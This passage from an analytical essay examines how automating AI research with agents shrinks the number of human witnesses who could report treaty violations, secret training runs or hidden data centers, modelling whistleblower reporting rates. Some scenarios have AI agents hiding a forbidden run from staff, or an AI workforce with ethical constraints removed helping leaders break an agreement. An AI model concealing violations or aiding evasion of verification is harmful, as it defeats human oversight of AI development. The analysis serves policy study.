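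People were least likely to review changes from 42 accounts that used automated tools to submit them in bulk. They reviewed fewer than 30 percent of those changes, down from about half in early 2024. Among projects that stayed active throughout, however, the figure was around 40 percent. Some of these accounts may run ordinary scripts rather than AI. Open-source projects also differ from AI companies' internal work, and a reviewer can understand a change without commenting on it.

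According to Bodkin and colleagues, no frontier AI company has published a measure of how well its staff understand what agents produce. The closest figures show how often people intervene, but a person may intervene because a result looks wrong without understanding the code behind it. Bodkin and colleagues add that a person can approve Claude-led work without understanding it.

The evidence shows that people know less about the code, but they can still know what a run is for, because even a researcher who never reads code knows what goal they gave the agents. According to the website Globaia's account of METR's study at Anthropic, AI also can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training. For now, some researchers must therefore still know those parts well.

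People on the edges of a project probably lose the most knowledge of it. At OpenAI, researchers now post less in one of the main channels for asking other teams for technical help, and attendance at office hours has also declined. The company knows of no other human-run channel where these questions are now being asked. Colleagues who answered them used to see parts of projects they didn't work on, and nobody had chosen those colleagues for their loyalty to a particular project.

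### Secrecy without automation

A company can keep its staff ignorant without AI by compartmentalizing the work, which is usually done to prevent theft. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organization RAND, describes five levels of protection for the methods behind advanced models. It illustrates them with an imaginary researcher, Dr. Chen, who selects training data and needs to know how another team's training recipe depends on that data.

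With no protection, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read. At level 1, Chen and every other employee can still open the other team's files. At level 2, Chen's manager has to ask the other team, whose leader sends only a summary. At level 3, the teams work under code names, staff sign a separate confidentiality agreement for each team, and software records what passes between the teams. At level 4, two people must approve the summary, and each team's data has its own encryption keys. At level 5, Chen doesn't even know who works on the recipe. Two researchers write the summary, a security officer reviews it, and staff carry it over on a removable drive.

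These benchmarks don't describe any company's actual rules. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think most leading developers may already follow practices close to the lowest levels, though they say many organizations still share knowledge openly. OpenAI's August restrictions on Astra were stricter, because staff had to run the model in higher-security research environments. The company didn't say in its report how many researchers can work in those environments.

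Even level 2 affects Chen much as automation would, because Chen now depends on somebody else's summary. If the recipe team were breaking an agreement, Chen would probably not find out. But a verifier can't treat such rules as a sign of cheating, since an honest company has good reasons to adopt them. Level 5 may also restrict travel and require staff to live on site, which would make them harder for a verifier to reach.

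Compartmentalization kept most of the Manhattan Project's workforce, including people who ran the uranium plants, from knowing that they were helping to build an atomic bomb. The project employed nearly 129,000 people at its peak, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*. Managers separated the working groups, and staff at the Los Alamos laboratory could discuss their work only with their closest colleagues. But the physicists who designed the bomb had to know what it was, and one of them, Klaus Fuchs, passed its secrets to the Soviet Union.

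An AI project could have a much smaller core group. Sella Nevo, who worked on RAND's security reports, told AI Frontiers that most work at AI companies doesn't require direct access to a frontier model's full weights, the numbers it learned in training. The strictest protections would therefore apply only to small groups.

Compartmentalization takes extra staff time because somebody still has to combine what the separate teams know. At level 5, answering one question from Chen takes two researchers, a security officer and the administrators who pass on the request. An agent with access to both teams' files could do it in minutes. It could read the recipe, work out which data would suit the recipe and tell Chen what to collect, without either team learning anything about the other. The project could then delete the agent's working notes and start the next task with a fresh copy, whereas a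 human scientist would remember the work.

An agent that can read every team's files is an attractive target for foreign spies, and the stricter security levels separate computer systems as well as people. A state that worries about spies would have to weigh the risk of theft against the risk that its own staff will talk. If it fears its staff more, agents make secrecy much easier to keep than it was in the 1940s.

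### A forbidden run with 200 staff and with 15

Suppose an agreement forbids training models to break into computer systems. A state trains one anyway, using 4,000 chips on a declared cluster for six weeks, and calls the job routine testing of an approved model. An expert with access to the details could tell that the job was training, because training changes the model and saves new versions along the way, while testing only runs it.

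The table compares two teams that could carry out the run. The numbers are invented but based on what people in each role would see.

| Work | Large team | Witnesses | Small team | Witnesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leadership and management | 15 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Data | 40 | 14 | 2 | 1 |
| Training code | 70 | 20 | 3 | 1 |
| Chip allocation and monitoring | 35 | 10 | 3 | 1 |
| Testing the model | 40 | 10 | 3 | 0 |
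| Total | 200 | 60 | 15 | 6 |

In the large team, the state tells only six leaders what the run is for, but the other 54 witnesses work it out from what they see in their jobs. Data staff handle working cyberattacks, programmers see the job saving new versions of the model, and cluster staff wonder why a supposedly routine test needs 4,000 chips for six weeks. Testers see the model get better at hacking.

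The small team has a higher share of witnesses, 40 percent instead of 30, because each person sees more of the project. But it has 90 percent fewer witnesses, and the state itself informed half of them. None of the testers is a witness, because agents run the tests and report only that the model passed.

Compartmentalization widens the difference between the large and small teams. In the large team it might cut the number of witnesses only from 60 to 25, because people still have to handle the attacks and repair the job. In the small team agents can do both, so the only witnesses could be the three leaders the state told, whom it presumably chose for their loyalty.

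The other 12 could still become witnesses if they read a false declaration, such as one that puts the number of chips at 400. But if an agent also allocates the chips, the three leaders may be the only people who know the real number.

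## Secret projects and the people who build and run data centers

In a declared project, the verifier knows where the chips are and can ask for a list of the people who work with them. In a secret project, the verifier has no location or staff list to start from and no schedule of visits to its building, and engineers have no declaration to compare with their own work.

Workers on a secret project need to know much less to recognize a violation. The hidden data center itself violates the agreement, so even a guard who knows nothing about AI can report it. The project would still need electricians even if AI agents replaced nearly all its researchers.

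### Experts and chips

Most AI research currently requires both human experts and chips. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) argues that it will require only chips once AI systems are good enough at research. Scher, also the lead author of MIRI's draft agreement, considers unknown data centers the hardest problem in verifying limits on research, especially if such AI systems exist before the agreement starts.

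The need for experts helps the verifier because there are few of them. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of researchers are relevant to frontier AI. The estimate draws on earlier figures from Scher and colleagues, who put the technical staff of the top AI companies at about 5,000, with hundreds in critical roles, and attendance at AI conferences at about 70,000. The number who could lead a project may be far lower. David Luan, then head of an AI research lab at Amazon, said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with the computing power to develop a frontier model.

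A verifier can keep track of a group this small. MIRI's draft suggests monitoring the jobs and whereabouts of people who used to work on restricted topics, so 30 of them leaving their employers in the same year and no longer publishing would attract attention. Scher also suggests sting operations in which investigators pose as recruiters for a secret project. Real recruiters risk exposing the project each time they approach someone, because anyone who turns them down becomes a witness. A project that uses AI agents instead of researchers avoids most of these risks of detection.

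Scher argues that automation both hurts and helps verification. AI systems are easy to copy and harder to detect than people, particularly small models that run on consumer hardware. But monitoring AI systems intensively raises fewer moral and legal objections than monitoring people intensively. That advantage applies mainly to declared projects, since verifiers can't monitor an AI system on a server they don't know about.

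A secret project would need a few things besides chips. It would need a model that can do research, which it would have to train or steal. Scher doubts that AI companies' security would stop a well-resourced state from stealing one. Somebody must also choose the project's goals, and the chips need a building, electricity and repairs.

Nuclear verification faces a similar problem. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) argues that AI can substitute for expert knowledge and so make secret weapons programs harder to monitor. Its model assumes a 50 percent chance of detection when the technologies that help proliferators and those that help inspectors are evenly matched. A bomb program still needs uranium or plutonium however good its AI is, much as a secret AI project needs chips.

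### How small a secret site can be

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that smaller data centers employ fewer people and leave fewer traces. They are also harder to see from space. According to 404 Media, analysts at Epoch AI count a site's cooling units and fans to estimate its power consumption and then its computing capacity. One automated classifier of satellite images found every data center above 10 megawatts (MW) in its sample but missed all four smaller ones.

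The table shows how the visible signs fade as a site shrinks. It measures size in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing capacity. The last column assumes that each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment visible from outside | Time to exceed MIRI's limit of 10^24 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
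| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual for a building this size | 3 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets | 29 days |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Small units like those on many shops and offices | 290 days |

The smallest site fits in a 12-meter container, and a handful of people could probably run it. An agreement as strict as MIRI's draft would therefore have to deal with violations that require almost no one to build or run the site. Other proposals prohibit only runs above 10^27 operations. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents would need about eight years for a run of that size, so a state that wanted to finish quickly would have to build a much larger site and employ more people.

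Research needs even fewer chips than training. Scher cites a finding that developers used fewer than eight H100-equivalents for about half of the innovations behind the advanced models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Nobody has a reliable way to find every cluster of that size. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret project that wanted to overtake its rivals would eventually need more computing power.

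The supply of chips limits how large a secret project could be. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. They conclude that a state could hide a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if it actively tried, though hiding one at the upper end would be difficult.

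### What the physical workforce could report

Construction needs the most people. Developers of remote AI data centers house hundreds or thousands of temporary workers in camps (monkeydust, *AI Data Center Developers Use Temporary Worker Camps for Remote Construction Projects*). One camp houses workers converting a Bitcoin mine in rural Texas into a 1.6-gigawatt data center. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW, so the Texas site could power about 1.2 million. A secret site would probably be smaller and need fewer builders, and a state could keep them in a guarded camp.

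Construction crews are only one of the groups that would know something about a secret site.

| Workers | What they could report | What they might not know |
|---|---|---|
| Construction crews | The location and size of the building, and its cooling system | Whether anyone installed AI chips there |
| Power engineers | How much electricity the site uses, day and night | Whether the load comes from AI, a cryptocurrency mine or a factory |
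| Chip suppliers and shippers | The number and type of chips, and the first buyer | Where the chips ended up, if middlemen resold them |
| Maintenance technicians | That the chips are running, and how they are connected | What the chips compute |
| Guards | Who visits, and how often deliveries arrive | What is inside the building |
| Finance and procurement staff | Payments and orders that match no known project | What the equipment is for |

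None of these people would normally know what the chips compute, and outside analysts have the same problem. According to TechSpot, Epoch AI says that even a perfect analysis of a data center may not show who uses it or how much. At a secret site, though, the verifier can act without knowing what the chips compute, because a credible report that 20,000 AI chips are running in an undeclared building would justify an inspection.

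To report a violation, a worker has to know that the site is undeclared, and a technician may assume that a well-guarded government data center is legal. A public register of declared sites would let the technician check. The register would be less useful at a military base if the agreement let governments keep the locations of some declared military clusters confidential.

Managers can also divide the evidence between groups. The builders may leave before the chips arrive, and the procurement office may order cooling equipment for one address and chips for another. The verifier might then need two or three partial reports to tell what the site was.

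### Whether a data center can run without people

Large training runs still need people on site. While Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, the cluster had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. At the same failure rate per chip, a run on 100,000 chips would stop about every half hour. Software can restart many jobs, but people still do common repairs such as unplugging and reseating the optical connectors between servers, cleaning dust from fiber cables and replacing failed links.

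The best evidence on running data centers without staff comes from Microsoft's Project Natick. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) describes how Microsoft sank a sealed capsule with 864 servers off the Orkney islands and left it there for two years. Fewer than 1 percent of the servers failed, about one-eighth the rate on land. Microsoft attributed this to the nitrogen inside the capsule and the absence of people, who bump into equipment and pull out cables.

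Natick is weak evidence that AI training could run without technicians. The capsule used 240 kilowatts and contained no GPUs, the kind of chip companies use to train large models. Nitrogen protects chips from corrosion but doesn't prevent the optical failures that interrupt large training runs. A state could install spare chips and connections and route work around each fault, but Teague and colleagues expect high costs and severe delays. They think only a well-resourced state that cared more about secrecy than efficiency would try this.

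Fewer technicians would know about a data center if it were underwater, but shipbuilders and sailors would also know about it. The project would need a shipyard that can build pressure vessels, and only 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines. It would also need one of the perhaps 20 to 30 ships that can lay the necessary power cables. Teague and colleagues think a secret data center is more likely to be underground or disguised as a factory, and technicians could work normally at either kind of site.

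Robots that could reseat connectors and replace servers would change this on land as well as underwater. The operating crew might then shrink to a few guards and engineers. Construction would still involve many people unless robots took over that too.

### Reaching workers the verifier doesn't know about

Verifiers can't interview the staff of a site they don't know about, so these workers would have to make contact themselves or talk to a spy. Scher thinks whistleblowers and intelligence gathering are likely to be the most effective methods against secret projects, and proposes anonymous reporting channels, rewards and asylum. Financial intelligence could also reveal chip purchases or rentals.

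AI may make human sources more valuable to intelligence agencies. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in a CIA journal, predicts that AI will make technical spying cheap, spread large amounts of disinformation and perhaps weaken the security of electronic communications. Agencies would then depend more on people with direct knowledge. Counterintelligence would also improve, because services could use AI to predict where spies will operate.

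A state can also watch its own workers closely. After Edward Snowden's leaks, the US National Security Agency began treating every employee as a possible risk and required two people to approve sensitive actions, according to AI Frontiers. A crew of 50 technicians is much easier to monitor this way than thousands of builders.

### Plan A's estimate of a secret Chinese project

*AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is a detailed scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development. Under the group's proposal, called Plan A, both countries would declare their AI chips, move them to data centers that the other side can inspect, and publish their research.

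The group estimates with 80 percent confidence that China could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The estimate assumes that China starts a year before the agreement and that both countries execute their plans competently. The median is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, compared with about 200 million worldwide at the start of 2029 in the scenario.

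"Unambiguous" matters because American intelligence might have strong suspicions it can't prove. The median also doesn't account for the chance that someone discovers the project after it has obtained the chips. The authors think discovery is very likely for a project with 500,000 H100-equivalents, the size they assume in their story of a Chinese violation, but they are less sure of this than of their other conclusions.

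In that story, the Chinese Communist Party builds the secret data center under a hydroelectric power station and fills it with smuggled chips. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, described the calculations for the power supply, the smuggling route and the speed of the project's research in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. He doesn't say there how many people would know about the site.

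The site could need a large workforce. With H100s, it would draw roughly 650 MW, though newer chips would use less. If the chips failed as often as Meta's and all worked on one job, a failure would interrupt the job about every six minutes. Splitting the work into smaller jobs would not reduce the number of failures. The technicians, guards and power engineers would probably have to keep the secret for years, which is a reason to expect discovery even if the smuggling succeeds.

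The authors think a secret project would be too slow to win a race even if nobody found it. In their scenario, legal AI research uses about half of the world's AI chips, roughly 200 times as many as the secret site has. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) gives a similar account, in which investigators trace 98.5 percent of existing chips through customer records and visible sites. A project with the other 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, the point at which AI systems rapidly improve their successors.

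Kokotajlo adds that anyone who expects a small secret project to reach superintelligence in two years should expect the main AI companies, which have far more chips, to get there within months. This is a good argument for having an agreement rather than none. It is less reassuring once an agreement is in force, because the rules would hold the legal projects back while the secret one moved as fast as it could.

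The estimate is most vulnerable to a discovery that lets AI learn with much less computing power. In an online discussion of the plan, one commenter warned that researchers might find and publish such an algorithm. Another thought this unlikely because about 90 percent of algorithmic progress depends on large-scale computing. A third asked how an agreement could survive if both governments had the algorithm, since each could run it secretly. Plan A acknowledges that new methods would spread to secret projects, since it requires companies to publish their research. It would therefore slow algorithm development and let most progress come from additional chips, which are harder to steal than ideas.

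Publication would also reduce the number of researchers a secret project needs. Its staff could copy methods from the legal projects instead of inventing their own, and AI agents could do much of the copying. A secret project under Plan A might therefore consist mostly of technicians and guards even before AI can do research alone.

### Why the starting date matters

Plan A describes secret projects as much more worrying if the agreement starts after AI has automated the coding involved in AI research. In its scenario, the agreement starts a year before that point. Plan A says that timing would work very well against secret projects and that an earlier start would be even better.

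Scher's argument helps explain why. If the agreement starts early, a state that wants to cheat must recruit experts from a small group that the verifier can watch. If it starts late, the state can copy an AI system that already does the research and hide it with the chips. The verifier would then have lost the experts as potential witnesses before it started work.

There may be little time left to start an agreement early. Kokotajlo's median estimate is that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028, and coding would probably be automated sooner. An agreement would have to begin by the end of 2027 to be in place a year before full automation. Astral Codex Ten estimates that preparing the monitoring equipment would take one to two years, so that work would have to start by December 2026 at the latest. Whistleblower programs don't need the equipment and could start first.

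The start of an agreement is also when physical workers can help most. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if the verifier tracks every new chip after the agreement starts, it only has to search for hidden chips made before then. A state that began building a secret data center a year earlier may already have finished it. The builders and suppliers would have done nothing illegal at the time and might not realize that their old project now violates an agreement. The verifier would have to find them, or publish the list of declared sites so that they could see that theirs was missing.

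## How the chance of a report depends on the number of witnesses

The forbidden training run in the earlier example had 60 witnesses with a large human team and six with a small team that used AI agents. Losing nine-tenths of the witnesses could reduce the chance of a report by less than nine-tenths, because several of the 60 might have reported the same violation, or by more, because the state chooses which six remain.

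### The basic formula

Suppose that each witness has the same probability p of reporting within a year, and that nobody's decision affects anyone else's. One witness stays silent with probability 1 − p. Independent probabilities multiply, so all n witnesses stay silent with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one report is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^n

Nobody has measured p for violations of an AI agreement. If p were 1 percent a year, the chance of a report in a given year would be 95 percent with 300 witnesses, 26 percent with 30 and 5 percent with five. To keep the chance at 95 percent, p would have to be about 9.5 percent with 30 witnesses and about 45 percent with five.

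If each witness has a 1 percent chance per year of reporting the forbidden run, the chance that at least one reports it within a year is 45 percent with 60 witnesses and 6 percent with six. But the run lasts only six weeks, and the chance of a report before it ends is about 7 percent with 60 witnesses and 0.7 percent with six. A later report could still lead to penalties or to limits on the finished model, but the state would already have the model. Hagen (2022) similarly argues in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* that many conspiracies need to stay secret only until the conspirators have achieved their goal.

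### What exposed secrets suggest about the reporting rate

The best-known attempt to estimate such a rate comes from research on conspiracy theories. In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, Grimes (2016) modeled how long a faked moon landing or a suppressed cure for cancer could stay secret. The model assumes that conspirators generally try to keep the secret, that leaks are independent, and that a single leak, deliberate or accidental, exposes the conspiracy. It leaves out discovery by outsiders.

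Grimes sets the expected number of leaks per year among N conspirators at φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N, where p is the chance that any one conspirator leaks in a year. The chance of exposure within t years is 1 − e^(−φt). Grimes estimated p from three real scandals, assuming that the chance of exposure had reached at least 50 percent by the time each came out.

| Scandal | People counted | Years until exposure | Estimated rate per person per year |
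|---|---|---|---|
| The US National Security Agency's PRISM program, which spied on internet users | 30,000 | 6 | 0.0004% |
| The Tuskegee study, in which US health officials withheld penicillin from Black men with syphilis | 6,700 | 25 | 0.0004% |
| Unsound forensic evidence from the FBI's laboratory | 500 | 6 | 0.0245% |

These rates are far below 1 percent. With 300 witnesses, the chance of a report each year would be 7 percent at the FBI rate and about 0.1 percent at the PRISM rate. If either rate applied to AI projects, whistleblowers would be a poor means of detection even before automation.

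However, Grimes chose inputs that make the rates as low as possible. The 30,000 people in the PRISM case are the agency's entire staff, and Grimes acknowledges that far fewer probably knew about the program. Counting only the people who knew would raise the rates considerably. The FBI, for example, had 28 specialists in hair analysis, at least 26 of whom gave misleading testimony. If only those 28 people knew about the problems, the same method gives a rate of about 0.44 percent, and the chance that 300 witnesses would produce a report in a given year would rise from 7 percent to 73 percent.

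Hagen agrees that an institution's size is a bad guide to how many people know its secrets. Hagen also argues that the sample probably makes secrets look easier to expose than they are, because all three scandals became public and nobody can count the secrets that never did. The sample also contains only three cases, and they are very different. Tuskegee researchers published their work openly in medical journals, while Edward Snowden took extraordinary personal risks to reveal PRISM.

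Hagen also discusses Dentith's objection that the people who exposed the scandals hadn't taken part in them. Snowden was a contractor who discovered the surveillance, and Frederic Whitehurst reported fraud by colleagues at the FBI laboratory. This is a problem for a theory about conspirators, but less of one for verification, because a witness under an AI agreement doesn't have to be an accomplice either.

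Counting whole institutions makes the estimated rate too low, while studying only exposed secrets makes it too high. An AI agreement would also change the rate. It would give witnesses a private channel to the verifier, which none of the three whistleblowers had, but they might also face a hostile state. The rate could be 1 percent, but it could also be 0.1 percent, in which case 300 witnesses would give only a 26 percent chance of a report each year.

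Grimes argues that conspiracies that stay secret probably do so because few people know about them, rather than because their members are unusually discreet. This conclusion is more robust than the estimates. At the lowest rate, a conspiracy could have about 2,500 members and still have a chance of exposure below 5 percent over five years. At the FBI rate it could have about 42, and at a rate of 1 percent only one.

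### How the chance falls over time

Suppose that a project starts with 300 witnesses and automation halves that number every year. The table again uses a rate of 1 percent a year. Both the halving and the rate are hypothetical.

| Year | Witnesses | Chance of a report that year | Percentage points lost per 10 witnesses removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 95% | – |
| 2 | 150 | 78% | 1.1 |
| 3 | 75 | 53% | 3.3 |
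| 4 | 38 | 32% | 5.7 |

The first 150 departures lowered the chance of a report by 17 percentage points, while the last 37 before the fourth year lowered it by 21. With 300 witnesses, the verifier could expect three reports a year, so most of the people who left would only have repeated what somebody else reported. With 38, it can expect one every two or three years, and anyone who leaves might have been the only person to come forward. A verifier that sees detection is still likely after half the witnesses have left could underestimate the effect of the next two halvings.

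The chance of a report also depends on when the violation starts. A violation that continues through all four years has a 99.7 percent chance of being reported, and nearly all of that chance comes from the early years. If the violation starts in the fourth year and the number of witnesses keeps halving, the chance that it is ever reported is only about 53 percent. People who left earlier can't report it because they don't know about it.

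Grimes's original paper got this kind of calculation wrong by putting the current number of conspirators into a formula that works only when the number is constant. For 5,000 conspirators whose number halves every ten years, the calculated chance of exposure peaked at 12 percent after 14 years and then declined. nmrqip (2016) pointed out in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, a comment on the journal's website, that the chance that something has already happened can't decline. Grimes's *Correction* (2016) replaced φt with the integral of φ over time, which adds up the risk from each moment as the group shrinks. The main results didn't change, because they assumed a group of constant size.

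The corrected formula still caps the expected number of leaks at one a year, so even a conspiracy of a million people would take about three years to reach a 95 percent chance of exposure. The basic formula has no such cap. For a few dozen people with low reporting rates, the two formulas give similar answers.

Both also treat a witness who has kept quiet for five years as no less likely to report than one who learned of the violation yesterday. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, which uses a later version of the model, calls the process "memoryless." Real whistleblowers don't seem to behave this way. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) examined 30 whistleblowers from 15 industries, in cases from 1978 to 2020. At least 67 percent first reported the wrongdoing within a year of discovering it.

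If most witnesses who don't report in the first year never do, a small group that has kept a secret for two years will probably keep it. The chance of a report would then depend heavily on how many new people learn about the violation each year, and a project staffed mainly by AI agents would need few newcomers.

### Shared loyalty

The basic formula also treats all witnesses as independent and equally likely to report, whatever the size of the group. The next table, again using invented rates, shows how the yearly chance of a report changes if any of these assumptions fails.

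| Assumption | 300 witnesses | 30 witnesses | 5 witnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent witnesses, each with a 1% rate | 95% | 26% | 5% |
| A 50% chance that nobody would ever report, otherwise a 2% rate | 50% | 23% | 5% |
| Leaders keep the most loyal, so the rate falls to 0.2% in smaller groups | 95% | 6% | 1% |
| People in smaller groups feel more responsible, so the rate rises to 5% | 95% | 79% | 23% |

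Witnesses may all stay silent for the same reason. They may all believe that the rival country is cheating too, or the state may have convinced them that it reads every message. If there is a 50 percent chance that no witness would report, the chance of a report can't exceed 50 percent, even with 10,000 witnesses.

Secret programs probably have more shared loyalty than ordinary companies. Hagen cites Fletcher Prouty, a liaison between the US military and the CIA in the early 1960s, who described some keepers of state secrets as professionals. Political operatives who leak to newspapers are a poor guide to their behavior. Shared attitudes can also keep people from recognizing wrongdoing. Any doctor who read the Tuskegee articles could have objected, yet the study continued for about 25 years after penicillin became available.

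Shared loyalty makes a report much less likely in large groups but barely changes the chance in small ones. In the table, it cuts the chance with 300 witnesses from 95 to 50 percent, while the chance with five stays at about 5 percent. Automation would then remove less protection than the basic formula suggests, because the large workforce provided less to begin with.

### Leaders choose who remains

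An average reporting rate can hide large differences between people. Suppose 270 of a project's 300 witnesses each have a reporting rate of 0.2 percent a year, while the other 30 each have a rate of 8.2 percent. The average is 1 percent, and the chance of a report is 96 percent. If the leaders remove only the 30 people most likely to report, the chance falls to 42 percent, although nine-tenths of the witnesses remain. If they then cut the group from 270 to 30, the chance falls to 6 percent.

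Until now, a project that needed hundreds of rare specialists couldn't be so selective. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that advanced AI would remove this constraint. Even dictators currently rely on soldiers, civil servants and workers, who can refuse orders or expose them. The paper cites the Saturday Night Massacre of 1973, when senior US Justice Department officials resigned rather than carry out President Nixon's order to fire the prosecutor investigating him. It also cites corporate whistleblowers and soldiers who refused to join coups. An AI workforce could be loyal to one person or a small group, who would no longer need anyone else's support.

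They are mainly concerned with a coup within a country, and they consider AI that surpasses top human experts. A treaty violation could require much less capable AI, because the leaders would only need agents good enough to replace the employees they distrust and could keep the others.

The possibility of refusal can prevent violations as well as expose them. If a state needs 200 engineers and expects some to refuse, it may never start. The formula omits this effect because it applies only once a violation is under way. Automation may therefore lead to more violations as well as fewer reports.

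AI systems might refuse too. Davidson and colleagues expect developers to face pressure to make these systems follow laws and ethical norms. But in one of their scenarios, a company builds a system to replace its senior engineers, and management rejects ethical constraints because they would reduce productivity. The system then follows any legal instruction. It might help break an international agreement if the company's government had declared the work lawful.

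Leaders can also misjudge who is likely to report a violation. About 80 percent of the insiders in Beri and Baker's sample were mid-level employees or executives, most were doing well in their organizations, and between 20 and 33 percent had taken part in the wrongdoing. At least 87 percent seemed to have moral motives, and at least a third also held a grudge. Seniority, success and complicity are therefore unreliable signs that someone will stay silent, and a state that kept only its senior staff might still keep a future whistleblower.

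Removing people can also make those who remain more likely to talk. Grimes considered a group in which each person's leak rate rises as fast as the group shrinks. If the number of witnesses halves every year while the rate doubles, the yearly chance of a report stays at about 95 percent. Grimes was thinking of conspirators who panic when others disappear, but a project that moves its researchers to well-paid jobs elsewhere would cause less alarm. Dismissed researchers might resent the project, but they could report only what they learned before they left. At least 77 percent of Beri and Baker's whistleblowers first reported while still in the job.

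### Responsibility in small groups

People are often less willing to act when someone else could, which psychologists call the bystander effect. If witnesses feel more responsible on a smaller team, each could be more likely to report. With thirty witnesses, the chance of at least one report in a year would be 79 percent if each had a 5 percent chance of reporting, three times as high as if each had a 1 percent chance.

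Campos-Mercade (2020), in *When are groups less moral than individuals?*, tested this with 378 people at the University of Hamburg. Participants started with €10 each and could pay €3 so that a person with nothing would receive €5. One payment was enough, so in a group everyone could hope that another member would pay. Participants paid 56 percent of the time when alone, 43 percent in pairs and 36 percent in groups of three.

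Individuals paid less often when they were in groups, but the person with nothing was still better off with more potential donors. If group members decide independently, these rates give a 56 percent chance of at least one payment with one potential donor, 68 percent with two and 74 percent with three.

The result depends on how many people are willing to act. In Campos-Mercade's model, a willing person values the outcome at b and loses c by acting, where b is greater than c. If willing people are rare, each of them acts, because nobody else is likely to. If they are common, each acts only some of the time, and the chance that at least one person in a group of n acts is 1 − (c/b)^(n/(n−1)). A single person who is certainly willing would always act, but when c is half of b, the chance that at least one person acts is 75 percent for two people and falls toward 50 percent as the group grows.

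The experiment supported the model. Willing participants were less likely to pay when they learned that most of their group had paid when alone. In groups of three, 40 percent of them paid, compared with 60 percent when most of the others had earlier refused. A single person was more likely than a group to produce a payment only when more than about 83 percent were willing to pay. Campos-Mercade found a similar turning point, around 80 percent, in 80 earlier studies of people helping strangers. That figure is less reliable because the same measurement appears on both sides of the comparison, which by itself creates some correlation.

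Few witnesses to a state's violation would be that willing to report it. Suppose that 1 percent of them would report in a given year if they were alone, and that these witnesses value exposing the violation twice as much as avoiding the personal consequences of reporting it. In the model, every willing witness reports in groups of up to about 70. In larger groups, willing witnesses sometimes leave the reporting to others, and the chance of a report stays at about 50 percent regardless of the group's size. Cutting the group from 300 to 70 would therefore not lower the chance of a report, but cutting it further to 30 would lower it to 26 percent, as in the basic formula.

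*Whistleblowing and diffusion of responsibility* (Choo, Grimm and colleagues, 2019) found a stronger effect in an experiment designed to study whistleblowing. One participant offered to divide a pot of money with others, but only that participant and one or two insiders knew how large it was. The insiders could pay to tell the others. When the pot was large, they had nothing to gain by telling, so only concern for the others could motivate them. About 60 percent told when they were the only insider, but only 20 percent did when there were two. If two insiders decided independently, at least one would tell 36 percent of the time, so the outsiders would be better off with a single insider.

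When the pot was small, insiders had a selfish reason to reveal its size, because the others might otherwise reject the offer as unfair. In that case, Choo and colleagues found no drop in disclosure when there was a second insider. Rewards for whistleblowers might therefore keep people in large groups from waiting for someone else to act.

Managers also show the bystander effect. In *Reporting Fraud* (2015), an experiment on managers' willingness to report a colleague's fraud, those with strong evidence were more likely to report it if they were the only ones who knew.

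None of these experiments compared 300 witnesses with 30, and none involved a risk of prison. The strongest effect, in the experiment by Choo and colleagues, was a threefold increase in the individual rate, but the example of 30 witnesses needs a fivefold increase to reach 79 percent. The effect also depends on witnesses knowing how many others share their knowledge, and an engineer in a compartmentalized project may not know whether five colleagues or 50 have noticed the same thing.

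### Finding out who reported

The person who reported a violation is easier to identify in a small group. If 60 people knew about the violation, the state has 60 suspects, but if only six knew, it can interrogate all of them. It can also trust the three leaders who planned the violation more than the other three. A detailed report narrows the search further, because perhaps only one person knew both the number of chips and the dates of the run. Even the supervised visits that Baker and colleagues propose wouldn't hide that inspectors later asked about a job only six people understood.

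Whistleblowers have good reason to fear retaliation. Between 57 and 67 percent of those in Beri and Baker's sample suffered it. The lower figure counts only confirmed cases, and the higher one adds all the cases left unclear by missing information. Employers unjustly dismissed 20 to 30 percent, and 13 to 23 percent received death threats. At least 43 percent had worried about retaliation before they reported.

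Only four of the 30, or 13 percent, are known to have sought anonymity. All four obtained it at first, but two, Chelsea Manning and Reality Winner, were later exposed. Beri and Baker suggest that distress may have impaired some people's decisions, and that others may have wanted publicity because it makes retaliation easier to see. They also warn that 13 percent is probably too low for whistleblowers in general, because they drew their cases at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers, and people who stay anonymous rarely become famous.

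The sample is also small, with 73 percent of its cases in the United States. It includes only people whose reports succeeded, so it can't show how many potential whistleblowers stayed silent out of fear. A verifier would need that number to estimate a reporting rate. Most of the organizations were very large, with a median of about 38,000 employees, so the cases offer little evidence about a team of 15. Retaliation by a state against someone who revealed a military secret could also be much harsher than retaliation by a typical company.

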